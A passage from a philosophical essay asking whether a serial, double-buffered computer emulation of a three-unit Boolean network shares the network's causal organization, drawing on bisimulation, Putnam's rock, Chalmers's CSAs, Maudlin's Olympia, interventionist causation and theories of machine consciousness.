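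The two systems, a|b and ab + ba, remain equivalent under a stricter comparison called bisimulation. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move the other makes and can still do so afterward. Bisimulation also distinguishes systems by when they make their choices, so a system that does a and then chooses between b and c is not bisimilar to one that makes the choice before doing a.

Splitting one of the actions distinguishes a|b from ab + ba. Van Glabbeek and Goltz, in *Equivalence Notions for Concurrent Systems and Refinement of Actions*, credit the example to Castellano, De Michelis and Pomello, who published it in 1987. Suppose a consists of a1 followed by a2. The system a|b can do a1, then b, then a2. The system ab + ba cannot, because once it starts a, it must finish a before doing b. So the two systems are equivalent only if a is treated as indivisible.

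The comparison could also record which actions can occur together. This separates a|b from ab + ba, since only the first can do both at once, but van Glabbeek and Goltz showed that splitting actions can break this kind of equivalence too. In their example, two systems match in every step, including steps that consist of several actions, but one of them has an additional option in which c runs alongside a followed by b. When c is split into c1 followed by c2, only that system can do c1, a, b, c2. A comparison of which actions had to come before which in each possible run does survive splitting. This ordering is partial because it leaves independent actions unordered. If the comparison also tracks choices, only some versions survive. In their later journal article, *Refinement of actions and equivalence notions for concurrent systems* (2001), van Glabbeek and Goltz report that the two most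 discriminating versions they considered do.

Unlike the actions in the standard example, those in the three-unit network interfere with one another. If a, b and c are the in-place updates of A, B and C, none of their six orders gives the right successor from all eight states. Updating the units simultaneously is therefore not equivalent to updating them in some order, even under interleaving semantics. The double-buffered program succeeds because it splits each update into a computation and a copy. It does all three computations before the three copies, which no ordering of whole updates could do.

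At this finer grain, a comparison of partial orders still distinguishes the emulation from the network. No unit in the network has to wait for another before updating, whereas the emulation's processor must finish the first line before it begins the second. An event structure, the kind of model van Glabbeek and Goltz use, would represent the first line as a prerequisite of the second. But B2 depends on A and C, just as B's next state does in the network, and would be the same whatever value the first line had put in A2.

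"Causal organization" could mean only which values depend on which, or it could also include which events have to wait for which. A CSA records only the dependence of values, and the emulation matches the network on that. Sprevak sees this narrowness as a weakness of CSAs in general. He argues that translating another kind of machine into a CSA loses information about how it works, including which of its operations are indivisible and what can happen synchronously. If he is right, the emulation may pass Chalmers's test partly because the test omits the biggest difference between serial and parallel machines.

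Scheutz (2001) argues in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* that implementation should be defined by bisimulation rather than by a one-to-one correspondence between physical and computational states. He accepts that systems that differ in causal complexity can then implement the same computation. He thinks this does little harm to the view that minds are computational, but he is unsure what it means for functionalism, which identifies mental states by their causal roles.

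None of this shows that the order of events matters to minds. Van Glabbeek and Goltz say that the right kind of equivalence depends on the question. They want an equivalence to survive splitting because engineers designing concurrent systems replace simple actions with more detailed processes and want to infer how the whole system will behave. Someone who denies that a serial emulation shares the network's organization would instead need to explain why it matters to a mind that B's update had to wait for A's when the result is the same either way.

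## Testing what the emulation would do in other states

Once the three-unit network has settled, it alternates between 100 and 001. A machine that plays a two-state tape, writing 001 and 100 alternately into three memory cells, goes through the same states. The definition of implementation requires the right transition from every state, including the six that no longer come up, so it excludes the tape machine. The main reason for accepting this counterfactual condition is that, without it, almost anything implements almost any automaton. It may seem odd, though, for a mind to depend on what a machine would do in states it never enters.

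### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for something close to this in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, and Chalmers goes through the argument step by step. Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and gravity from the changing surroundings of an ordinary object, such as a rock, keep altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. One can therefore group all theStates it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes under the label "100", and all those from the other three minutes under "001". With these labels, the rock alternates between 100 and 001 as the network does. The same method works for any finite-state automaton without inputs and any object that never repeats a state.

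If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds, so Putnam concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

Some critics object that a collection of physical states from alternate minutes is not a natural state of the rock, but Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection. He objects instead that the labels only describe what happened. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a physical state with no label, so being in 100 did not reliably cause it to go to 001. Putnam argues that each state determines the next, but he takes as given everything that acts on the rock during the following minute, which is not part of the rock's earlier state. The labels also leave out the network's other six states. No physical state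 of the rock counts as 111, for example, so nothing makes it true that the rock would go from 111 to 110. The rock matches a trace of the automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run, but not the automaton's table.

Putnam anticipated an objection about counterfactuals and replied that they depend on which possible situations are most similar to the actual one, which he thought too vague to build on. Chalmers answers that his conditionals involve no such comparison. They require the system to make the right transition from a given state however it got into that state, much as a law of gravity has to hold in all circumstances and not only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

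### The clock and the dial

This reply is not enough, as Chalmers himself shows, because a slightly more elaborate object gets around it. The object needs a clock, which reliably passes through a long series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For the three-unit network, three dial settings are enough:

| Dial setting | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 | Tick 6 | Tick 7 |
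|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 100 |
| 2 | 011 | 101 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 100 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

"110" now means the clock is at tick 4 and the dial is at 1 or 2. The object reliably goes from every combination of tick and dial setting to a combination labeled with the right successor, so it satisfies all eight conditionals, provided the clock never runs out of ticks.

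Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that finite-state automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind. Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. He shows that an object with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input–output behavior. With those two additions, a machine that answers zero to every number also implements the automaton that tests whether the number is prime before answering zero. Likewise, two people who behaved alike would implement the same automata if each carried a dial and a video camera.

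Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial state automaton (CSA), which requires a separate physical part for each component of the state. The clock and dial have no separate parts for A, B and C, so they do not implement the network's CSA. Chalmers also argues that a system is very unlikely to satisfy a CSA's state-transition table by chance. With 1,000 components and ten possible values for each, the table imposes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints, one for each state.

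The count seems to prove less than its size suggests, because it gives the odds for a mapping fixed in advance. The labels on the clock and dial are chosen afterward to fit, so they can satisfy any number of constraints. The requirement that the parts be separate and independently variable must therefore be the main thing that rules out the clock and dial.

### The test on the three-unit network

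The test covers the eight conditionals about whole states and the twelve about single units. The table below gives each unit's next state for every combination of states of the two units it reads. "Used" marks the combinations that occur while the network alternates between 100 and 001.

| Unit and what it reads | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads B, C | 0 (used) | 1 | 1 (used) | 1 |
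| B reads A, C | 0 | 0 (used) | 0 (used) | 1 |
| C reads A, B | 0 (used) | 1 (used) | 1 | 0 |

The tape machine satisfies two of the eight conditionals about whole states, from 100 to 001 and from 001 to 100, and only when the tape is at the matching position. If someone sets the cells to 111, the machine next writes either 001 or 100, but the correct successor is 110. If someone sets them to 110, the machine writes the correct successor, 100, only if that state is next on the tape.

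The double-buffered emulation satisfies all eight, and all twelve about single units. It computes the next state from the values in the cells at the start of its cycle, whether the program or a person put them there. The starting states 000, 011, 101 and 110 test each of the twelve once. The other four states test each of them again with the unit's own state reversed, which confirms that no unit's next state depends on its current one.

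For larger networks, only the conditionals about single units are practical to test. A network of a thousand on–off units has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, but if each unit takes input from ten others, there are only 1,024,000 conditionals about single units. This shortcut assumes that each unit depends only on those ten, which one has to establish separately, for example by reading the program.

One can also test the dependencies while the emulation is running by changing one memory cell at the start of a network step and comparing the result with what would otherwise have happened. For example, turning A off in state 100 changes only C in the result, so C depends on A.

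| State | Change by hand | Next state | Next state without the change | Dependencies shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A off | 000 | 001 | C on A |
| 100 | B on | 100 | 001 | A on B, C on B |
| 100 | C on | 111 | 001 | A on C, B on C |
| 001 | A on | 111 | 100 | B on A, C on A |

These four changes reveal all six dependencies in the network. The fourth change is needed because B goes on only when A and C are both on, so changing A has no effect on B while C is off. On the tape machine, none of the four changes has any effect, because the tape overwrites the altered cell along with the others.

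The timing of the change matters. Suppose the emulation is in state 100 and someone turns B on just after the first line has read it. A2 is then computed from the old value of B and C2 from the new one, so the step ends in 000, which is the successor of neither 100 nor 110. This is more a limit on the test than a fault in the emulation, because the mapping assigns a network state to the cells only at the start of a cycle.

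### Trivial implementations with separate parts

A system can have a separate region for each element and still lack the network's causal organization. Suppose each of three regions contains its own clock and dial, all set alike, and we read A from the first region, B from the second and C from the third. As long as the three agree, the regions go through the right states from all eight starting points, though no region affects any other. Changing one region by hand reveals this independence. If the regions are at 100 and someone moves the second region's clock back one tick, B turns on and the state becomes 110. The network would go from 110 to 100, but the first and third regions carry on as before, and the result is 001.

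A defender of the trick could link the regions rigidly so that their states can never conflict. The trick would then pass the whole-state test, because nobody could turn B on without moving the other two regions. This is why it matters that Chalmers requires the parts to be independently variable and not just in different places.

Chalmers also describes a false implementation that meets this requirement. Each component copies the entire contents of all the components at every step, so any combination of parts leads to a new state that one can label correctly. With three components, the machine triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. For an automaton as complex as a brain, it would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. Chalmers still counts this as a flaw in his definition, because a machine that merely accumulates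 records does not seem to have the right causal structure. He suggests the definition needs a further condition, such as a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those they were introduced to avoid. The three-unit network is a CSA of this kind. Brown also objects that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, which makes it a poor guide to how a machine reaches its results. The example of the linked clocks and dials suggests that the worry about trivial implementations, which Sprevak shares, is a serious objection if one checks only whole states that the machine can reach on its own. The objection is much weaker against the test that the serial emulation passes, in which one changes a single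 part and leaves the others alone.

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, grants for the sake of argument that Chalmers's conditions rule out rocks and walls as implementations, but thinks computational explanations would survive even if they did not. Researchers start with a system that can already do something, such as add or see, and ask how it does so. A computation helps explain the ability only if the system can use the results. People cannot use a rock to add, because they cannot detect the differences in it that would stand for numbers. This seems a good defense of computational psychology, but it does not help decide whether an emulation has experiences, since a machine could presumably have them without being useful to anyone.

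### Maudlin's argument against the counterfactual condition

The counterfactual condition stops rocks and recordings from counting as implementations, but Maudlin argued in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that it also makes experience depend on machinery that does nothing. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) points out that his argument does not depend on Putnam's conclusion that everything implements everything. Maudlin assumes that counterfactual restrictions block this conclusion, and asks what follows for consciousness.

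Maudlin states the argument for Turing machines, which read and change symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. He tries to show that three claims cannot all be true:

- Any machine that goes through a certain computation has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has an experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- A system's experience during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so an object that does nothing and affects nothing makes no difference.

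He starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, that runs the program for a toothache. Her tape is a row of water troughs, in which full means 1 and empty means 0. For one starting tape, he notes which trough Klara visits at each step and rearranges the troughs in that order. If she returns to a trough, he adds a second one at the later position and connects the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. A simple arm can now travel from left to right, filling and emptying troughs as it passes. It makes the same changes as Klara in the same order, but what it does doesn't depend on what the troughs contain. The arm is a recording of the run, so by the second claim it has no toothache.

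Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. He puts a float at each trough, and a latch holds it at the height the water will have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. A chain connects the float to a block that jams the gears of a spare copy of Klara, which is set to the state Klara would have reached at that step. If the water is at the wrong height, the float moves and pulls out the block, and the copy takes over while another chain stops the arm. The whole apparatus, which he calls Olympia, does what Klara's program requires whatever the tape contains.

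When Olympia runs on the original tape, however, no float moves, no chain pulls, and the copies of Klara stay still, so the arm does everything. By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache, and by the second, the arm alone does not. But Olympia and the arm alone have the same physical activity, so by the third claim they must have the same experience.

Because removing so much machinery might seem to change the activity, Maudlin also considers smaller changes. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the copy would jam if it started. Alternatively, the chains could rust over many runs until they would break if pulled. In either case Olympia no longer supports the counterfactuals, and the toothache would have to stop even though nothing happens differently.

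Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue against the natural reply that a change in the counterfactuals is itself a change in the activity. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes where the ball would have gone after a different launch, but not the path it actually takes. He also imagines two recordings of a brain that match in the firing of every neuron, although someone cut an unused synapse between the first recording and the second. A computational theory seems to allow that the person was conscious only during the first recording.

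Maudlin concludes that the counterfactuals are not enough and that the actual causal connections matter as well. He leaves open that the right computational structure is necessary, and that a brain of silicon or water pipes could be conscious if its parts acted on one another as neurons do. He also doesn't count a machine's strangeness against it, even if it completes only one cycle every thousand years. Chalmers mentioned Maudlin's argument in a footnote to a 1996 paper and said it needed a detailed treatment of its own. In that paper, he argued that the counterfactuals matter because cognition requires being able to function in more than one way, and a wind-up toy could go through all the states of a person's life without that ability.

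### Idle memory in a serial emulation

The argument matters especially for serial machines because most of their parts are idle at any moment. When the processor computes B2 := A and C, it reads two cells and writes to one, and the other three cells do nothing. In a network of a thousand units that each read ten others, a machine step involves 11 of 2,000 cells. If only active parts can contribute to experience, almost none of the emulated network contributes at any instant.

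Maudlin's third claim, however, concerns activity over a period, and during one network step the double-buffered program reads and writes every cell. The value in B helps to produce A's and C's next values on every round, even if B stays off for the whole run. Olympia's spare copies of Klara, by contrast, contribute nothing throughout the run.

A different version of the emulation comes closer to Olympia. Suppose the program stores each unit's rule as a list of four answers and looks up the one it needs. While the network alternates between 100 and 001, the processor reads only six of the twelve stored answers, the ones marked "used". If someone erases the other six, the machine continues exactly as before, but it no longer implements the network's CSA. Erasing them is like letting the chains in Olympia rust.

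### Replies to Maudlin

*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia is not computing, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. Without the floats and chains to stop it, the arm would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs. The active-cause condition separates Olympia from a serial emulation, in which the stored values do cause the next ones. It is less clear whether the condition excludes Olympia completely, because when the arm releases a float over a full trough, the water holds the float up and so plays a small part in letting the arm continue. The condition also does not distinguish the intact machine from the one with erased answers. The values in the cells are active causes in both, but only the intact machine makes the right transition from every state.

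Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* (1993) that Maudlin confuses performing a particular computation with running a program. She imagines a water machine that can multiply any two numbers but is only ever given pairs that include a zero. The parts that would handle other pairs never move, yet nobody would conclude that a computational account of multiplication is impossible. She holds that being in a particular conscious state depends on what is happening at the time, while being a conscious system also depends on what would happen given other inputs. She accepts that the arm alone has the experience, although it is not a conscious system, and that leaves blown into the right arrangement could briefly have an experience too.

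This removes the contradiction by giving up the second claim, but it also defeats most of the purpose of the counterfactual condition. If the arm can have a toothache, then a tape that reproduces a brain's states might have the brain's experiences, and an emulation would not need to pass the test to share them.

Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* keeps more of the condition. He holds that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the program. So idle extra structure is unnecessary, and a system can implement a program running on some possible inputs without implementing it running on others. Applied to the stored answers, this would seem to mean that the damaged emulation still runs the network's program while it alternates between 100 and 001, because the parts that respond to those states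 are intact. The tape machine would not run it, because its cells have no disposition to affect one another. These verdicts are plausible, but they require weakening Chalmers's definition, which requires every transition in the table.

*Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015) accepts that Olympia computes but denies that she has the architecture of an ordinary Turing machine. It classes her with Turing's O-machines, which get some answers from an outside source, or oracle, instead of working them out. The two kinds of machine differ in where someone could intervene on their basic operations.

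A small version of Olympia connects the two-state tape machine to a stopped copy of the serial emulation. If any cell holds an unexpected value, a latch stops the tape and starts the copy. When someone turns B on in state 100, the latch releases and the copy correctly produces 100. The combined machine passes every test in the table of changes made by hand. But the tape machine was running before the change, and the copy produces the result after it. In an ordinary serial emulation, the same three lines handle both cases. So anyone who changes a cell should check which mechanism produces the result as well as whether the result is right.

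These replies separate a serial emulation from Olympia fairly well, but they do less to explain why erasing an answer that the processor never reads should matter to a mind. Someone who thinks experience depends on the full CSA has to say that it matters, and someone who follows Klein has to accept a smaller set of conditionals. The same choice arises for wired networks, since A's hardware could have a fault that would show only if B were on. The serial machine is at a special disadvantage only if experience depends on what is active at each instant, because the wired units all work at once and the emulated ones are updated one at a time.

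## Causation that passes through shared memory and a central bus

Turning A off in state 100 changes C, so C depends on A in the emulation as it does in the network. In the network, a wire carries this influence directly from A to C, whereas in the emulation every influence between units passes through the processor and the same few lines to memory. Someone could accept that the emulation makes all the right transitions and still suspect that this indirect route changes its causal organization.

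### The path from A to C

An ordinary computer is a stored-program machine, or von Neumann machine. *Entangled Life and Code* (2026) describes it as having one memory that holds both the program and the data, and a control unit that decodes instructions and coordinates the movement of data. The bus is the set of lines between memory and processor, and registers are the few storage places inside the processor. With two data registers, R1 and R2, the line C2 := A xor B becomes four instructions: load A into R1, load B into R2, replace R1 with R1 xor R2, and store R1 in C2. Copying C2 into C takes another load and store.

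The processor also has to fetch each instruction over the bus. To execute "load A into R1", the control unit sends out the instruction's address, and memory returns the instruction. The control unit decodes it, sends out the address of cell A, and puts the value that comes back into R1. The table shows the steps of C's update from state 100.

| Instruction just completed | R1 | R2 | C2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
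| (before C's update) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Load A into R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Load B into R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 := R1 xor R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Store R1 in C2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (A2 and B2 copied into A and B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Load C2 into R1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Store R1 in C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If A had been off, every 1 in the table would be a 0. The influence is therefore a chain of ordinary physical dependences, and the state of cell A is one of the causes. The address only connects the cell to the bus, and the cell's own charge or voltage determines what appears there.

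The chain is long, though. If each fetch, load or store counts as one transfer, updating C takes 11 transfers and a full network step takes 34, including one for the instruction that sends the processor back to the start. In the wired network, A and B feed a gate at C, and C takes the gate's output at the next clock tick.

*Algorithmic Causality*, another post on the blog Logos Con Carne, doubts that machine code has a definite causal organization. Its example is a fragment that loads two values, adds them, and increases a counter if the sum is not zero. The blogger says that the addition might be meant as an "or", and that only the programmer's intent determines which it is.

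Wired circuits have this ambiguity too. If a high voltage means "off" instead of "on", a gate that computed "or" now computes "and". Swapping the labels in the three-unit network changes A's rule from "B or C" to "B and C", whether the network is wired or emulated. A still depends on B and C, and not on itself, whichever labeling anyone intended.

### Two causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each part of a system and an arrow from each part to whatever it directly affects. The wired network's graph has three points and six arrows, one from each unit to each of the other two. The graph of the emulation's hardware has the processor in the middle. Arrows run both ways between the processor and each of the six data cells, and one way from the program cells to the processor, but no arrow joins two memory cells.

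This second graph would look the same for any three-unit network run by the same method, even one in which A affects nothing. The hardware allows every unit to affect every other, and the program determines which ones do.

The six links reappear if the graph also records time, with a new point for each register after each instruction. The three lines that compute new states contain six load instructions, and each plays the same causal role as one wire. For example, loading A in the third line lets A affect C. Each load overwrites the register's previous contents, so nothing carries over from one link to another. The emulation has the same six links as the network, but they use the same registers at different times.

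Because the units share registers, one fault can change the rules of all three. If R2 sticks at 0, A copies B, C copies A, and B never turns on. A fault that made every load return 0 would cut all six links and send the machine to 000 from any state. In the network, breaking one wire between units affects only the unit that wire feeds. A power failure would stop all the wired units at once, but the power supply is a background condition and, unlike the bus, does not carry the units' states from one to another.

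The emulation also stores the network's connections as data. C depends on A because an instruction in the third line contains A's address. If someone overwrites that address with C's, the rule becomes C' = C xor B, which removes the link from A and gives C a link to itself. Making the same change in the wired network requires moving a wire. This difference has no effect during a normal run, because the program never changes itself.

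Finally, a stored value has an effect only when the processor reads it. Changing cell A and restoring it between two reads would have no effect. In the wired network, the same change would reach the gates at B and C immediately, although it would have no lasting effect if it ended well before the next clock tick.

### Cutting one link at a time

Whether these differences are differences in causal organization depends on what causation is. On the interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward has done much to develop, A causes C if some outside change to A would change C. A is a direct cause if some such change would still change C with all the other variables under consideration held fixed.

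Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables one includes. If they are only the states of the units at successive network steps, A directly causes C in both machines. If they also include the registers, A causes C indirectly in the emulation, because holding R1 fixed blocks A's influence. Including the voltage on the wire likewise makes A an indirect cause in the wired network, and neurons affect one another through intermediaries such as axons and synapses. All of these systems have intermediaries, so the emulation differs only in that all its links share the same one.

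Interventionists also care whether one can disrupt a causal relationship while leaving the others intact. A small edit to the program is enough to do this, even though everything runs through one bus. To cut a link, one replaces the load instruction that implements it with an instruction that puts a fixed value in the register. The value is 0 for links into A or C, but it has to be 1 for links into B, because "A and 0" is always 0, which would cut B off from both of the other units.

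| Link cut | Fixed value | New rule | Start | Next state with link cut | Network's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0 | A' = C | 110 | 000 | 100 |
| C to A | 0 | A' = B | 001 | 000 | 100 |
| A to B | 1 | B' = C | 001 | 110 | 100 |
| C to B | 1 | B' = A | 100 | 011 | 001 |
| A to C | 0 | C' = B | 100 | 000 | 001 |
| B to C | 0 | C' = A | 110 | 101 | 100 |

In every row, only the unit at the end of the cut link goes wrong. Cutting the corresponding wire and connecting the loose input to a fixed voltage would have the same result.

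Editing the program, like cutting a connection, is a physical intervention, because the instruction is a physical part of the machine and changing it changes what the processor does from then on. One can also leave the program alone and interfere with R1 just after the third line loads A. This disturbs the link from A to C for one network step and affects no other link. Only a lasting fault in the shared hardware is bound to affect several links.

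Some serial programs fail this test. Suppose a program stores the network's eight-row table and looks up the whole next state at once. It makes all the right transitions and responds correctly when someone changes a cell by hand. But the link from A to C can't be cut at any single place in the machine. Cutting it requires changing four of the eight rows, because C's next state has to be different whenever A is on.

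The five-line program that needs no spare memory fails differently. If the first line's reading of A is fixed at 0 and the program starts from 100, it ends in 111 instead of 001, so A and B are wrong but C is right. Fixing any other reading of A, at 0 or 1, does not cut the link from A to C either.

Chalmers's definition of implementation does not require links that can be cut separately, so these two programs may still implement the network's combinatorial state automaton (CSA). The double-buffered program resembles the network more closely than the definition requires. It seems to be the best candidate for a serial machine with the same causal organization, and the one against which an objection to shared hardware must succeed.

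### Replacing the wires

Chalmers would answer such an objection by saying that causal organization does not include how links work, so replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one leaves the organization unchanged. That example concerns a single link, whereas the emulation sends six links through one path. But digital telephone exchanges also put many calls on one line, by giving each call its own recurring time slot, and this does not change who is talking to whom.

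In the comments on *Algorithmic Causality*, a reader applies the same idea to the brain. An artificial neuron sends its result to a register in a central computer instead of along a wire, and the next neuron regularly queries the computer for the register's contents. The blogger accepts that a brain ought to work if artificial neurons replace the natural ones one for one, but still denies that a numerical simulation has the brain's causal organization.

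Units can share a communication path without sharing a processor. Suppose the three units of a network, A, B and C, are separate chips that update together, but post their states to one common memory and read one another's states from it. All six links between them now depend on the same memory and bus. Most people would probably still call this the same network with different cabling. If so, a shared bus cannot by itself deprive a serial emulation of the network's organization, and any objection has to be that one processor does the work of all three units. Chalmers thinks even this makes no difference, and he imagines a single demon maintaining all the causal links in a brain.

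One could instead argue that the three chips are no longer the same network, because their links can all fail together. Brains share this feature to a limited extent, since a neuron reaches its targets through one branching axon, and a cut near the cell body severs all its outgoing links. But different neurons have separate axons, and nothing in a brain carries all its traffic as a computer's bus does. Chalmers's principle answers the objection only for those who already agree that the units are the relevant parts, because if the bus counts as a part, the pattern of dependence has changed.

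### Wiese's argument from causal flow

The philosopher Wanja Wiese gives a reason to treat the detour through the processor as relevant. Wiese and Friston (2021) distinguished conscious systems from systems that merely simulate conscious beings, and Wiese developed the distinction in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Wiese does not rule out conscious machines. Ruhr University Bochum (2024) quotes Wiese as looking for features of conscious living beings that artificial systems could have in principle, but that computer simulations lack.

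The argument uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. The principle divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states around it, and the "blanket" states between them, which include the system's sensory states and the states through which it acts. A living thing has to stay in a small range of states, such as a body temperature near 37°C. States outside this range have high surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a state's probability. Variational free energy is never lower than surprisal, so keeping it low also limits surprisal.

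Under certain conditions, one can treat the internal states as encoding a probability distribution over the external states, and their changes as steps that reduce free energy. The process then has both a physical and a computational description. The physical description determines the computational one, but not vice versa, so a computer could perform an organism's computations by quite different physical means. Wiese assumes only that the right computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms, and asks what else a machine might need.

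Wiese identifies four features that conscious organisms have and ordinary computers lack:

- Their hardware strongly constrains what they compute.
- Their computations use relatively little energy.
- They stay in existence partly by performing those computations.
- The causal flow in the computational description matches the causal flow in the physical one.

Wiese doubts that saving energy or staying in existence is necessary for consciousness in machines, which leaves causal flow as the remaining candidate. Consciousness may have evolved several times in very different bodies, which suggests that any hardware constraints are quite general. Saving energy helps a species survive, but it is hard to see why a conscious being would have to do it. Requiring it to stay in existence may also be too strong, because that would prove that we are not conscious beings in a simulated world.

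In an organism, the internal states involved in the computation also interact physically with the blanket, which interacts with the outside world. A von Neumann machine that simulates the organism stores representations of all three in memory, and they affect one another only through the processor. Suppose A represented the inside of an organism, B its sensory surface and C the outside world, with no direct link between A and C. In a wired version, B would physically lie between A and C. In the emulation, the processor reads and writes all three cells, so B lies between A and C only in the program.

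Wiese recognizes that a difference in causal flow could be irrelevant to consciousness, so the argument needs a further step. A brain in a vat could in principle go back into a body without changes to its internal structure, and so could a brain made of silicon chips. If one computer simulates both a brain and its surroundings, one could not move any part of the computer into a robot in this way. Copying the program to the robot would leave the original hardware behind.

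Wiese links this to the idea that consciousness does not depend on one's point of view. A simulated storm may be wet for simulated people and dry for us, but a simulated agent cannot be conscious from inside the simulation and unconscious from outside. So Wiese suggests asking whether the agent's physical basis could interact with our world as it does with the simulated one. The natural reply is that moving the software should be enough. Wiese has no decisive answer, and says only that the conscious beings we know of are different, which may matter.

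The argument about detaching the brain seems to show less about shared processors than Wiese needs. It works because the same computer simulates both the brain and its surroundings. If a serial computer emulates only the brain, and real cameras and motors handle its inputs and outputs, one can unplug the computer and install it in another body, even though the emulated neurons still affect one another only through the processor. A brain and its world simulated on two serial computers joined by a cable would also be easy to separate. Being detachable is therefore a different property from having the right causal flow, and is little evidence of it.

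The causal-flow condition also faces the problem about directness. Neurons affect one another through intermediaries, so the condition must forbid something narrower than intermediaries in general, either shared intermediaries or the separation of memory from processing. Wiese thinks that computers without this separation might satisfy the condition. Campero and colleagues mention this kind of position, which denies that computation is enough for consciousness but accepts that digital systems with suitable hardware could be conscious. In integrated information theory, the hardware layout of stored-program computers also counts against them, but the theory relies on a measure of causal powers rather than a comparison between two descriptions of the same process.

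### Feedback in the algorithm and feedback in the hardware

A similar question about hardware arises for recurrent processing theory, a neuroscientific account of conscious vision. According to this theory, conscious seeing requires higher visual areas to send signals back to lower ones after the first sweep of signals from lower to higher areas. A 2023 report led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long pointed out that this could be a requirement on the algorithm or on the hardware.

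In implementational recurrence, signals return to the same physical units. Algorithmic recurrence requires only that the same operations are applied again to their own results. A network without feedback loops can have algorithmic recurrence if it has enough layers and each layer repeats the operations of the one before. For example, running the three-unit network for six steps would take a starting layer and six more, each with its own A, B and C. Signals would pass through each layer once and never return to the same units.

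The report used algorithmic recurrence as its indicator of consciousness. It had adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, and it noted that standard AI systems do not give each artificial neuron its own piece of hardware. Algorithmic recurrence is a fairly weak condition, but Simon and Long report in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* that language models like OpenAI's GPT series did not meet it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes a similarly undemanding version of the theory, according to which any structured feedback may be enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.

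The serial emulation has algorithmic recurrence, and it also has a kind of physical feedback that the layered network lacks. If someone turns A off in state 100, C stays off at the next step, so A is off one step after that, when it would otherwise have been on. The change has traveled from cell A through cell C and back to the same cell A. But the circuits that compute the new values don't belong to any particular unit.

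| Machine | Can a unit's state affect the same hardware later? | Does each unit have its own computing hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Wired network | yes | yes |
| Serial emulation | yes | no |
| Layered network without loops | no | yes |

The emulation thus has part of what implementational recurrence requires. Whether that is enough depends on whether a physical unit must compute its own next state or only store it. This cannot be settled by examining the brain's feedback loops, because neurons do both.

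Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) argue in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that the same neuroscientific theory can be a claim about computation or about physical causal structure. On the physical reading, recurrence requires components to influence one another simultaneously, so the sequential feedback in a serial machine does not count. They apply this even to graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, may combine information from everywhere in a text, but the hardware moves data between memory and processing units on a fixed schedule. The transistors doing one part of the calculation do not constrain those doing another in the way that connected neurons constrain each other. They think neuromorphic chips, which copy the layout of brains and can store data where they process it, are more likely to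 have the required causal structure.

They also consider whether ordinary hardware might qualify at a coarser grain, where the components are functional modules instead of transistors. They look for modules that read from and write to a shared state, whether changes in one module spread widely through the system, and whether cutting a key link causes a general collapse. The three-unit emulation does well by these standards if its units are treated as the modules. Its units share a memory. Turning A off in state 100 leaves the network stuck in 000, and cutting the link from A to C or from C to A eventually does the same. Cutting the link from B to C doesn't affect the alternation between 100 and 001, because B stays off throughout.

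The wired network must give exactly the same results, because the emulation follows the network's rules from every state and with any one link cut. Tests of this kind may distinguish an integrated system from a loose collection of modules, but they cannot distinguish a network from a faithful serial emulation of it. To exclude the emulation, Chandaria and colleagues would have to rely on the finer grain and explain why a mind needs its components to constrain one another simultaneously, when acting in turn produces the same response to every change.

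## Emulations that run inside other virtual machines

So far the processor has run the emulation's program directly, but many programs run inside virtual machines. A virtual machine is a machine that a program realizes by running on another machine. For example, a laptop can run software that behaves like an old game console, and the console's games then run on that software. One virtual machine can also run inside another. The double-buffered program for the three-unit network might run inside an interpreter, a program that reads another program's text and carries it out line by line.

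| Layer | What its state consists of | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Units A, B and C | All three units update |
| Six-line program | Variables A, B, C, A2, B2 and C2, and the current line | One line |
| Interpreter | The program's text, a list of the variables' addresses, some working values | One stage of handling a line |
| Processor | Memory cells and registers | One machine step |

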